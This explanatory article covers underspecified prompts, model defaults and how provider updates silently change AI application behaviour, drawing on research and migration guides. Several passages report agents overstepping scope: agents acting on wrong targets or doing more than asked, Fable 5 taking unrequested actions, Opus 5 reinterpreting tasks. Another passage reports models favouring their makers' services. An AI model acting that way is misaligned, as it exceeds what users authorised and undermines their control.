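# Underspecified Prompts and Changes in AI Agent Behaviour After Model Updates

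## What is an underspecified prompt?

A prompt is the text that instructs a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. An underspecified prompt leaves out requirements that matter to the people who will rely on the output. Where the prompt gives no instruction, the model follows its default behaviour. Many companies build products on prompts and run them on models that another company trains and regularly replaces. A new model can have different defaults, so the product may get worse even if nobody changes its prompt and nothing crashes.

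*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a trip advisor. The developer's prompt is fairly careful. It sets the task (personalised recommendations, itineraries and tips), lists the subjects to cover, rules out bookings and payments, asks for a friendly, casual tone, and tells the model to clarify ambiguous preferences. A user then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. The answers all follow the stated instructions, but they differ in whether they include weather warnings, visa reminders or follow-up questions.

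The follow-up questions are a less clear case than weather and visas, because the full prompt does instruct the model to ask users for details such as interests and dietary restrictions. It doesn't specify whether the model should still ask when the user wants a finished plan. The prompt doesn't mention weather or visas, so a traveller may book outdoor activities for a week of storms or arrive at the border without a required visa.

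Yang and colleagues define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". A requirement is one checkable thing that the output should satisfy, such as a visa reminder for foreign trips. Every prompt omits nearly everything one could ask for, so whether it is underspecified depends on which requirements are essential, and people will disagree about that. To allow for this disagreement, Yang and colleagues had three annotators pick the important requirements for each task in their experiments, and kept any requirement that at least one annotator chose. The same prompt, with no mention of visas, can therefore be underspecified for a company that sells foreign trips and complete for one that sells only domestic tours.

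*LHAW* (2026), a study of long agent tasks, uses "underspecified" more narrowly, only for requests that lack information needed to solve the task. By that standard the trip advisor's prompt is not underspecified, since the model can plan the trip. The broader definition suits commercial applications better, because the damage there usually comes from output that looks finished.

### Omission, ambiguity and conflict

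Omitting a requirement is a different fault from wording it ambiguously or giving conflicting instructions, though people often group the three together. Software engineers have long distinguished them. As Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, the IEEE recommends that software requirements be complete, unambiguous and consistent, and a prompt can fail each of these criteria separately.

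*A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one-line examples. "Generate test cases" omits the format, scope and criteria. "Make it better" is ambiguous because "better" could mean faster, shorter or easier to read. A request for a code summary "with extensive detail" contains a conflict because the model cannot be both brief and exhaustive.

Larbi and colleagues put all three faults into the same programming exercise, which asks for a function that computes the volume of a triangular prism. When they removed the word "triangular", the model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input, which made it useless for the original task. When the exercise described the prism as a "three-sided form stretched across a distance", the model computed the area of a triangle and ignored the stretching. When the description mixed a request for code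 output with one for a textual formula, the function returned both.

Instructions can interfere with each other even when they are logically compatible. One of the tasks Yang and colleagues studied is explaining code to a learner. An explanation can be accessible to someone with minimal coding knowledge and also describe the error handling, yet adding an instruction to do one made the models worse at the other.

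The distinction matters because omissions are harder to find than the other faults. A careful reader can spot an ambiguous phrase or two conflicting instructions in a prompt, but an omission leaves no text to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) adds that users are rarely in a position to know what information the model lacks, while the model can fill the gap with an assumed value and answer confidently.

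Completion rates can fail to reveal that a prompt is missing constraints. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, agents completed 0.5 percentage points more tasks when the constraints were missing altogether than when they had full instructions, but every completed run failed the constraint checks. When the constraints were ambiguous, agents completed fewer tasks than with full instructions.

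### What can change under an application

A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. It keeps no memory from one call to the next. Developers turn it into a product by adding a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user input. The trip advisor's prompt is a system prompt. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps and acts through tools, for instance by searching the web, querying a database or editing files. The harness is the software around the agent. It supplies the prompts, tools and settings, carries out the tool calls and determines when the agent stops.

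People use the terms "scaffolding" and "harness" loosely. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffolding (system prompt, tool descriptions and so on) from the harness, which runs the loop, but notes that for products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "harness" means everything except the model. The broader sense is more useful for tracing why an application changed.

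Developers select a hosted model by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model, while others are aliases, which the provider can point at a new version. Google moves its alias gemini-flash-latest to each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to the model behind the alias chat-latest on June 24, August 6 and October 7, each with advice to use other models in production.

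You can't always tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot. A snapshot fixes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, but Anthropic can still change the software around the model, such as safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word. Anthropic warns that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

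So an application can change in four places:

- the model itself;
- its default settings, such as how long it reasons before it answers;
- the provider's or the harness's own prompt, meaning text that reaches the model without the developer having written it;
- the developer's prompt.

The developer fully controls only the prompt. Pinning a snapshot removes most of the risk from the model until the provider retires that snapshot.

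Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes several of these changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten long waits. On March 26, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that capped text between tool calls at 25 words and most final responses at 100. Broader evaluations later showed that this line caused a 3% drop.

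Users noticed problems, but none of the three causes was a change to a model's weights. Most users had never chosen a reasoning effort, so their results changed when the default did. Anthropic had found no regression from the April line in several weeks of internal testing, and its evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems users reported. By April 20 it had reversed or fixed all three causes.

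### Why nobody notices the loss

A regression is a change for the worse in something that used to work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes regression tests as checks that an agent still handles all the tasks it used to, and recommends a pass rate of nearly 100%. These tests cover only the tasks somebody thought to include. A silent regression raises no error, and no existing test detects it.

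After a model update, an agent can stop reliably following even a stated requirement without anyone noticing at first. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, imagine a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet model update, it occasionally fails to do so. No error appears, satisfaction scores begin to slip, and weeks go by before anyone spots the pattern. But because the instruction is in the prompt, anyone who compares the output with it can see the failure and write a test for it in a few minutes.

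The visa reminder has no such protection. Suppose the old model gave it by default. The developer reads a few itineraries, likes them, and has no reason to add the reminder to the prompt or test for it. Then a new model leaves it out. The new itineraries are fluent and friendly and contain no bookings, so every test passes. Rereading the prompt does not reveal the omission, because the new output complies with every line, and the provider could fairly reply that its model did nothing wrong. The only evidence of the change is in the old model's outputs, if somebody kept them.

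*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested coding models and found that running the same prompt several times and looking for answers that disagree often fails to reveal such gaps. Given an underspecified task, a model may settle on a single interpretation, sometimes an incorrect one, and repeat it on every run. Deliberately removing detail from task descriptions made this up to 5.5 times as frequent on individual benchmarks. It is unclear whether this is as common in travel advice, but where it happens, a developer can mistake the model's default for a settled rule until they switch models.

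Reading sample outputs also has limits. Yang and colleagues point out that some requirements apply only to certain inputs, as the visa reminder applies only to trips abroad. Others concern rare but serious failures, such as suggesting a dangerous activity. Others are hard to judge by eye, and few readers will check whether the sights in an itinerary are close to one another.

Underspecification is a much bigger problem for developers than for people in a chat. Someone chatting with a model needs only one good response and can fix most gaps by asking for what's missing. A developer writes the prompt once, for thousands of requests, and isn't there when the answers arrive. The trip advisor's users could ask about visas themselves, but the travellers who most need the reminder don't know to ask, and a correction in one conversation doesn't help the next customer. Models do fill many gaps acceptably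 (about four in ten in the main tests by Yang and colleagues), which is why the remaining gaps go unnoticed.

### How ordinary software compares

Specifications had gaps long before language models existed. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) finds them even in the standards that govern how devices exchange messages. These standards define message formats formally, but explain in prose what the receiver should do. The formats allow an enormous number of valid messages, and the prose gives no clear answer for some of them, even if every sentence in it is correct.

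Yang and colleagues argue that prompting makes an old problem worse, and compare prompts with conventional machine-learning models and conventional software:

| | Prompts | Conventional machine-learning models | Conventional software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the specification | Instructions and examples in everyday language | Training data, model design and training pipeline | Usually everyday language, sometimes formal notation |
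| Way of working | Trial and error | More structured experiments | Systematic requirements and design work |
| Change over time | Frequent, with little version control | Periodic, with some version control | Often tracked and deliberately limited |
| Result of a gap | Inconsistent, unexpected behaviour | Poor results on new data, biased models | Unmet customer needs, errors in edge cases |

Much of the left-hand column describes habits that developers can improve. They write short prompts because they expect the model to supply common sense, and they add an instruction when they see something go wrong. A team can put its prompts under version control and retest them at each model change, as Badagi and colleagues urge.

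Even with better habits, a language model fills gaps in a prompt differently from how a programmer fills gaps in a requirement. A programmer who receives an unclear requirement will typically notice and ask. The code models that Larbi and colleagues tested could not reliably tell clear task descriptions from unclear ones, scoring between -0.1 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and they wrote code regardless. If a programmer guesses instead of asking, the guess stays in the source code until somebody edits it, whereas a language model guesses again on every call and the developer has no file that shows what it guessed.

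## What do models assume when the prompt is silent?

Models meet some unstated requirements almost every time and others hardly ever. Yang and colleagues measured this most fully, using the trip advisor, the code explainer and a third application that writes product descriptions for an online shop.

### How the experiment worked

Yang and colleagues took 200 inputs for each task from existing datasets and drew up 20 requirements per task, 60 in all. Of these requirements, 35% came from published prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proposed another 23% by brainstorming ways the application could fail, and the remaining 42% by looking for faults in answers from three smaller models. Most requirements concerned content, such as a visa reminder, while ten concerned style and five concerned format. Forty percent were conditional, meaning they applied only to certain inputs.

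Each test prompt contained a one-line description of the task and ten of the task's 20 requirements. The selection moved along the list from one prompt to the next, so every requirement appeared in ten prompts and was absent from ten. This allowed each requirement to be compared when stated and unstated, in prompts with the same number of requirements.

Validators then checked whether each output met each requirement, including those its prompt left out. Some validators were Python scripts. For the rest, one model wrote a step-by-step checking plan and another carried it out. A human annotator reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them on average.

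### What the models guessed

The main test used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and o3-mini, so the results describe models from 2024 and early 2025. When a prompt omitted a requirement, accuracy (the share of outputs that met it) fell by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% in the worst case. Still, in 41.1% of cases the model met the unspecified requirement at least 98% of the time, which Yang and colleagues count as guessing it correctly.

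That standard is strict, since each task had 100 test inputs and a model could fail on at most two. A trip advisor that adds a needed visa reminder nine times in ten does not count as having guessed the requirement, although a developer who reads a few itineraries would probably think it had. Validators' mistakes could also lower a requirement's measured pass rate below the threshold.

The models guessed 70.7% of unstated format requirements, such as opening with a summary or avoiding special characters, but only 39.9% of content requirements and 32.0% of style requirements. The format figure is the least certain of the three because it is based on only five requirements.

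The bigger difference for a developer is between requirements that always apply, which the models guessed 53.2% of the time, and conditional ones, which they guessed 22.9% of the time. Even the 22.9% may be too high, because the validators had instructions to pass any output to which a requirement did not apply. A model could therefore score well on a rarely relevant requirement without ever meeting it when it applied.

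Developers seem to be poor judges of what they need to write down. The models guessed 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts, which means many of those instructions were redundant. They guessed only 21.5% of the requirements that came from faults in model outputs. Part of that gap is expected, because some model had already missed each of these requirements. But only 14.3% of the requirements in published prompts were conditional, the kind that most needs to be stated.

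The 41.1% figure therefore depends on which requirements are on the list. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson planning, the share fell to 25.1%. The figure also depends on the model, since o3-mini guessed about a fifth more requirements than Llama did. Current models may well guess more, though tests of coding agents in 2026 still find large gaps. Guessed requirements also varied more than twice as much between prompts as stated ones did, and they were more likely to get worse when the model was updated.

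### Where defaults come from

Researchers have measured default behaviour much better than they have explained it. Companies build a language model in two broad stages, and either can create a default. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing and code. In post-training, the company shapes how the model responds, often by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer.

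Yang and colleagues think post-training explains why models are good at meeting format requirements. Requirements such as an opening summary are nearly universal, so training could have built them in. They did not test this, but it is plausible, because people comparing answers to all sorts of questions would often reward a clear summary and would seldom see a case that called for a visa reminder.

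Other defaults look more like habits learned from public code. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to add a feature to a small web application. The task left six choices open, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or as text. When there was no relevant code to copy, all four agents had the same default for each choice and followed it in 359 of 360 runs.

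Two of the agents used Anthropic models and two used OpenAI models, so one company's preferences cannot easily explain the agreement. Shared patterns in public code might explain it, but Zhu and colleagues also point out that each default was the most direct way to write the feature, and several capable programmers might choose it independently.

*Broken by Default* (2026) argues that models' default choices come from their training data, using a specific flaw as evidence. When a C program calculates how much memory to request, the calculation can overflow and give too small a number. The models consistently left out the check that prevents this, as does most C code on the internet. An explicit instruction to write secure code improved results by only 4 percentage points on average and had no measurable effect on the memory tasks.

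When asked to review their own code, the models detected 70 of 89 such flaws, so an inability to recognise the flaws does not fully explain why they wrote them. Imitation of common code is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment does not establish it. Most of the models were also fairly old.

A third possible source is a behaviour specification, a document in which an AI company states how its models should behave, including when instructions leave something out. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, contains defaults that developers and users can override. Such a document is good evidence of what a company wants but weaker evidence of why a model does something, because training can fail to produce the intended behaviour or produce it for other reasons. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tested whether any default came from a specification.

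### When repeated answers agree

Running a prompt several times can fail to reveal its gaps, as the coding experiments in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* showed. In its main setting, the study sampled ten programs from a model for each task and ran them on the same inputs. If all ten behaved identically, the model had settled on one reading of the task, which the study calls semantic collapse. This is harmless if the reading is right, but "detrimental" if every program fails the tests.

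One task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the tests expected the largest whole number. Nothing in the repeated answers suggested that the prompt could be read another way.

The study measured detrimental collapse in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three sets of problems, first with the original descriptions and then with deliberately underspecified ones:

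| Benchmark | Original descriptions | Underspecified descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short beginner problems) | 10–16% of tasks | 23–55% of tasks |
| HumanEval (self-contained functions) | Over 3% of tasks | 1.07 to 3.67 times the original rate |
| LiveCodeBench (competition problems) | 18–32% of tasks | 0.92 to 1.00 times the original rate |

MBPP is better evidence than LiveCodeBench that missing detail causes the problem. LiveCodeBench problems are hard, and a model can make the same mistake ten times on a hard problem even when the description is clear. The study attributes LiveCodeBench's high rate partly to difficulty, and making the descriptions vaguer barely changed it. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench descriptions also include sample inputs and outputs, which make up for some of what the text leaves out.

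Disagreement between answers is still a useful warning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it averaged 2.79 times as high across the underspecified tasks. However, agreement does not show that a task was clear. Drawing more samples helps only slowly. With GPT-4.1-mini, going from 10 to 25 samples cut detrimental collapse on the original MBPP tasks from 11.1% to 8.5%. The study estimates that it would take about 300 samples per task to bring the chance of missing another reading below 1%.

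The same weakness affects tools that ask the user a question only when the model's answers disagree. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1-mini, the user got a wrong program without being asked a question in 11% to 49.7% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### What programmers leave out

The vague tasks in those experiments were artificial. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) examined real ones, using logs from a Google tool that lets programmers select code and describe a change. The prompts were typically a single sentence of 15 words or fewer. The work later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice*.

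About 7% of roughly 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt word for word, a sign that the first result had disappointed. Nam and colleagues collected cases where the tool's edit was unsatisfactory and compared it with the code the programmer eventually wanted. In 72 such requests, they found five kinds of missing information, with up to two per request:

| What was missing | Requests | Example |
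|---|---|---|
| Specifics | 28 | Which type a new variable should have |
| A plan for making the change | 28 | Which of several possible methods to use |
| The programmer's intent | 12 | What "make it simpler" should preserve |
| Knowledge of the codebase | 11 | Where to find the library to add |
| Location or scope | 6 | Whether to change one function call or all of them |

The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often short prompts work. The researchers judged five of the 72 prompts satisfactory as written, so the prompt was not always at fault. When a model that had seen the desired code rewrote the prompts, the tool produced the right edit in 43 of the 72 cases. A second system, which had to infer the missing details from the surrounding code alone, fixed about 27% of the 33 failures in a separate test set. So programmers leave out some details that can be inferred from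 context and many that only they know.

Programmers often supply missing details as they go. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 real coding sessions, found that they specify what they want over several turns, sometimes with messages as short as "Nope, still gray." This works while someone is watching, but it helps less when an agent works alone. Missing scope is then a more serious problem than its low count suggests. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents underspecified instructions for managing software systems and found that they systematically acted on the wrong target or did more than the task required.

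### Which tools coding agents choose

Someone who asks an agent to "add caching" wants the program to keep frequently used data where it can be retrieved quickly. They may not have considered which product should do this, so the agent chooses. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 such requests without naming any tools. Its most common single choice was to write the feature itself instead of using an existing product.

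A follow-up, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, used the same prompts with newer models. Custom code rose from 11% of choices with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 21.4% with Claude Fable 5. For caching, Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own solution, while Fable 5 did so 57% of the time. Fable 5 was more consistent in other categories, choosing Stripe for payments in all 21 cases and GitHub Actions for automated testing and deployment in all 55.

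The caching result shows that a reasonable default can still surprise a developer. Sonnet 4.5 typically used Redis, a separate program that several copies of an application can share. Fable 5 often wrote a small cache inside the application, with an explanation that this suited a single copy. All 16 of its hand-written caches came with a note naming Redis as the later replacement. A developer who runs several copies and doesn't read the note could end up with caches that hold different data.

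Amplifying sells similar benchmarks to software vendors, so it has an interest in showing that these choices matter. It also tested the models months apart, so changes to Claude Code itself may explain some of the difference.

Models may also favour their own makers' services. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 20 kinds of task that services from several companies could handle. Ten of the models were affiliated with one of those companies, and three were not. Six of the ten chose their own company's services significantly more often than the unaffiliated models did. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it grew to 39.2 points when the model worked as an agent on a ten-file project.

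Early choices tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, it stayed with Google about 90% of the time in later files that did unrelated jobs. Catal and colleagues caution that this does not show intent or cause. A model may, for example, have seen more documentation for one company's services.

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models also favour Python and widely used libraries. This often produces reliable code, but it could entrench popular tools further as model-written code becomes training data. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents followed the norms of each language, such as using React for web interfaces in TypeScript.

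These defaults matter most in a new project, because nearby code can settle choices that the prompt leaves open. When Zhu and colleagues filled their application with code that made the opposite choices, the agents abandoned their defaults in 359 of 360 runs, though the prompt's instruction to follow existing conventions probably helped. Agents adopted a pattern in 347 of 360 runs when it appeared in three files for the feature they were extending, but in only 13 of 360 when the three files were for a neighbouring feature.

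### Security that nobody requested

Security is a harder case, because insecure code can do everything the user asked. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents 450 programming tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and replayed an attack on it.

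Six leading agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score. The agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated policy. Every task contained a known trap, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult cases, so these results are not failure rates for everyday code.

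*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a milder result on a different benchmark. With no security reminder in the prompt, 65% of the working programs a model wrote directly withstood every attack, compared with 70% to 75% of those an agent wrote. The samples were small, with 28 results per prompt in the direct test. Together, the two studies suggest that models handle many routine risks by default but miss a large share of the subtle ones.

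Asking for security helps, but it can also change other parts of an application. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each build 100 web applications from plain prompts, then build them again with a paragraph of security requirements added. With the paragraph, automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems. But the applications used roughly twice as many outside software packages, and the agents often added login features to applications that had no users. The extra packages brought more warnings about serious known vulnerabilities, although serious findings in the agents' own code fell by nearly half.

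Andročec counted scanner reports rather than confirmed flaws. Even so, the one-third reduction is much larger than the 4-point gain in *Broken by Default*. The difference may come from the newer models or from the paragraph's concrete instructions, such as how to store passwords, but the two studies measured security too differently to tell.

Surrounding code affects the security of the code agents write, as well as its style. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents write safer code when nearby code already guards against the relevant vulnerability, even without being told to copy it. The same agent with the same prompt can therefore write safer code in one project than in another.

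### How well models supply each kind of requirement

The percentages for format, style and conditional requirements count only near-perfect compliance, while the security figures count individual programs, so the two cannot be compared directly.

| Kind of unstated requirement | Example | How well models supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Open with a summary | Often: 70.7% guessed, though from only five requirements (Yang and colleagues) |
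| Style | Use a friendly, casual tone | Less often: 32.0% guessed (Yang and colleagues) |
| Conditional | Warn about storms if the travel dates call for it | Seldom: 22.9% guessed (Yang and colleagues) |
| Safety, measured as code security | Block a malicious file upload | Unevenly: 16.4–25.1% of hard tasks both working and secure (Wu and colleagues); 65–75% of working programs withstood attack on another benchmark (*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*) |
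| Scope | Change only the test server | Unreliably: agents hit wrong targets or exceed the task, with no comparable overall rate (*Coding Agents Are Guessing*) |

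## Why does a model update change behaviour that nobody meant to change?

A prompt and its tests rule out many behaviours, but they usually leave more than one that follows every written instruction and passes every test. The old model behaves in one of these ways and its successor can behave in another, so an update can change the application's behaviour even though the prompt still works and no test fails.

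### Two models that both pass

Suppose the developer of the trip advisor has one test for each of three instructions in the prompt. Two other things matter to travellers, but the developer has neither written them down nor tested them.

| Requirement | Stated and tested? | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a plan for each day | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Keep a friendly, casual tone | Yes | Pass | Pass |
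| Make no bookings or payments | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| Mention visa rules for foreign trips | No | Does it | Doesn't |
| Put neighbouring sights on the same day | No | Doesn't | Does it |

The old and new models both pass all the developer's tests, but those tests don't show how a model handles requirements they leave out. After the update, travellers get a better route but no longer get the visa reminder. Even a developer who tested all five requirements could miss this loss by looking only at the average score, because each model meets four of the five.

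Five yes-or-no requirements allow 32 combinations. Fixing three leaves four combinations, and each further requirement that nobody states or tests doubles the number. In the main experiments by Yang and colleagues, each prompt left ten of the task's 20 requirements unstated, which by the same count leaves 1,024 combinations. Long tasks leave more requirements unstated. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls the points where Claude has to guess what the user wants "unknowns" and observes that more work brings more of them.

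Forbidding a behaviour removes one option but doesn't specify what the model should do instead. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* gives an example from web design. By default, Opus 4.8 favours cream backgrounds, serif type and terracotta accents. If the prompt forbids cream, the model tends to switch to another fixed palette.

Developers add instructions when they see something go wrong, so the finished prompt is largely a list of corrections to one particular model. A new model doesn't need all the same corrections, and it may need others that nobody has written. On points the prompt doesn't cover, the developer had looked at the old model's output and accepted it, so an update is more likely to do harm there than a random change would be.

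### The same problem in training

The idea of underspecification is older than prompting. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues described it for conventional machine-learning models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2022). Engineers usually train such a model on one part of a dataset and test it on a part they held back. D'Amour and colleagues call this process underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same test score. Which model the engineers get then depends on incidental choices, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting values.

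The simplest illustration D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model of an epidemic, early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. Forecasters can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 gives a growth rate of 0.3 a day, and so does β = 0.4 with D = 10. Both fit the early data equally well, but at the peak about 23% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 40% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two forecasts whose peaks differ by orders of magnitude, and the computer's starting value of D determines which one it produces.

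They found the same pattern in large models. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in random seed. The copies performed almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's standard score was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on damaged images.

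A medical example is closer to what happens in a product. The team trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the last training stage. The copies varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A hospital choosing between those two by test score would have had no reason to prefer either.

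D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a better-known kind of failure, in which the training data contain a misleading pattern. For example, one skin-cancer model had learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Any copy trained to do well on those photographs would also rely on the marks. When the training data instead fit several possible rules, the copies fail in different ways, and some may not fail at all.

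Similarly, a prompt that leaves something unspecified can work well for years on one model and badly on the next, whereas a harmful instruction causes problems in every model that follows it.

### How prompting adds a second layer

A company that trains a language model tests it on benchmarks and on its own evaluations. These tests leave many details of the model's behaviour unspecified, and training determines them. A developer's prompt narrows the model's behaviour for one application but also leaves some details open, and there the model does what it learned to do in training. The next model can score higher on every benchmark and still behave differently where the prompt gives no instructions.

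The comparison with D'Amour and colleagues is imperfect, because their copies differed only by chance. A new commercial model differs from the old one in its data, its training and often its size, and many of the changes are deliberate. But the deliberate changes are general. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes the model's default style as more concise and direct, and warns that customer-facing products may need explicit instructions about warmth, explanation and formatting. A more concise model might well drop a visa reminder that no prompt requests. If it did, the loss would be an unintended result of OpenAI's decision to shorten answers.

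Something similar may explain the results of Yang and colleagues. They conclude that updates tend to make models better at meeting stated requirements, because newer models follow instructions better, but can make them worse at meeting unstated ones, because their defaults differ. For example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce skimmable output between two snapshots less than three months apart.

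Application developers also have less control over the model than the engineers in the earlier studies, who could retrain it or add constraints to its training.

### How successive models fill the gaps

Anthropic's and OpenAI's guides for developers moving to a new model show that the way models handle what a prompt leaves unspecified changes from version to version. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that prompts written for earlier models could give unexpected results. Earlier models had interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, but Opus 4.7 takes them literally.

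The guide to Opus 4.8 says more specifically that the model does not carry an instruction over from one item to another, so a developer who wants a format in every section has to ask for it in every section. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes the same trait in another line of Claude models. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-5.5 interprets prompts literally and thoroughly, and tells developers to treat it as a new family of models to tune for, not a drop-in replacement.

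Anthropic makes a second claim about Opus 4.7 that seems to conflict with the first. *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) says that the model handles ambiguity better than Opus 4.6 and needs less direction on ambiguous tasks. Both claims can be true because they concern different situations. A model may apply a formatting rule only to the section the rule names, and also find a sensible way to start on a vaguely described bug.

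Developers, though, can't easily tell in advance which situation a prompt creates. An instruction to list opening hours for museums could leave the model to decide whether to include temples and galleries, or a model that reads it literally could list museums only. Anthropic published no measurements for either claim, so it is hard to say how widely each one holds.

Models also differ in how much they do without being asked. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 checks its own work unprompted and can widen a task by adding steps or applying its own judgement about what the task should be. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* mentions that Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup copies of code.

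OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions, and that it may stop when the user expected it to carry on. This is sensible in a conversation, but when an application plans trips overnight from submitted forms, nobody is there to answer the question and the traveller gets no itinerary.

In its launch announcement for Astra, OpenAI describes a compromise in Codex. The model can ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where it can, but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. The model still has to judge which decisions are consequential, and a later version may judge differently.

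These changes don't all run in one direction, as they would if each model simply improved on the last. The next table shows how three habits changed across the Opus line, based on the guides already mentioned and, for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. A subagent is another agent that the main agent gives part of its work to.

| Habit | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
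| Delegating to subagents | Strong tendency, even for simple jobs | Fewer subagents by default | Delegates more readily than earlier models |
| Length of answers | Wordier than Opus 4.7 by default | Depends on how complex the task seems | Longer than earlier Opus models |
| Going beyond the request | Tends to add files and features nobody requested | Opus 4.8 does not infer unstated requests | Can add steps or reinterpret the task |

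An instruction that corrects one version's behaviour can therefore make the next version behave worse. For example, if a developer added an instruction to make Opus 4.8 delegate more, the same instruction might make Opus 5 delegate far too much.

Small updates bring such changes too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 as mostly drop-in. But at higher effort levels in a coding product, Anthropic saw Fable 5.2 start subagents to review its own work, which Fable 5.1 had not done on the same tasks. The guide warns that subagents can account for a large part of a session's cost.

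Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that sell the models, and they seldom give numbers. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) provides a small independent check based on 2,837 Claude Code tasks from a single user. After the move from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, average tool calls per task rose by 44%, from 8.9 to 12.9, and output was about 2.5 times as long. The cost per task hardly changed, at $2.44 for one model and $2.56 for the other, so anyone who tracked only cost would have missed the change in behaviour. Because the data come from one user, they can't establish how widespread the change was.

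The guides can list only habits that show up across many applications. Most of the defaults that a particular product depends on, such as whether the model mentions visas, are too specific for them to cover. A developer who reads the guides will learn that answers have become shorter, but will still have to work out what the shorter answers leave out.

### Settings that nobody chose

A request to a model contains settings as well as a prompt. Developers leave many settings out, so the provider's defaults apply. These defaults can change with the model, just as behaviour that the prompt doesn't specify can. For current models, the most important of these settings is reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before and between its actions.

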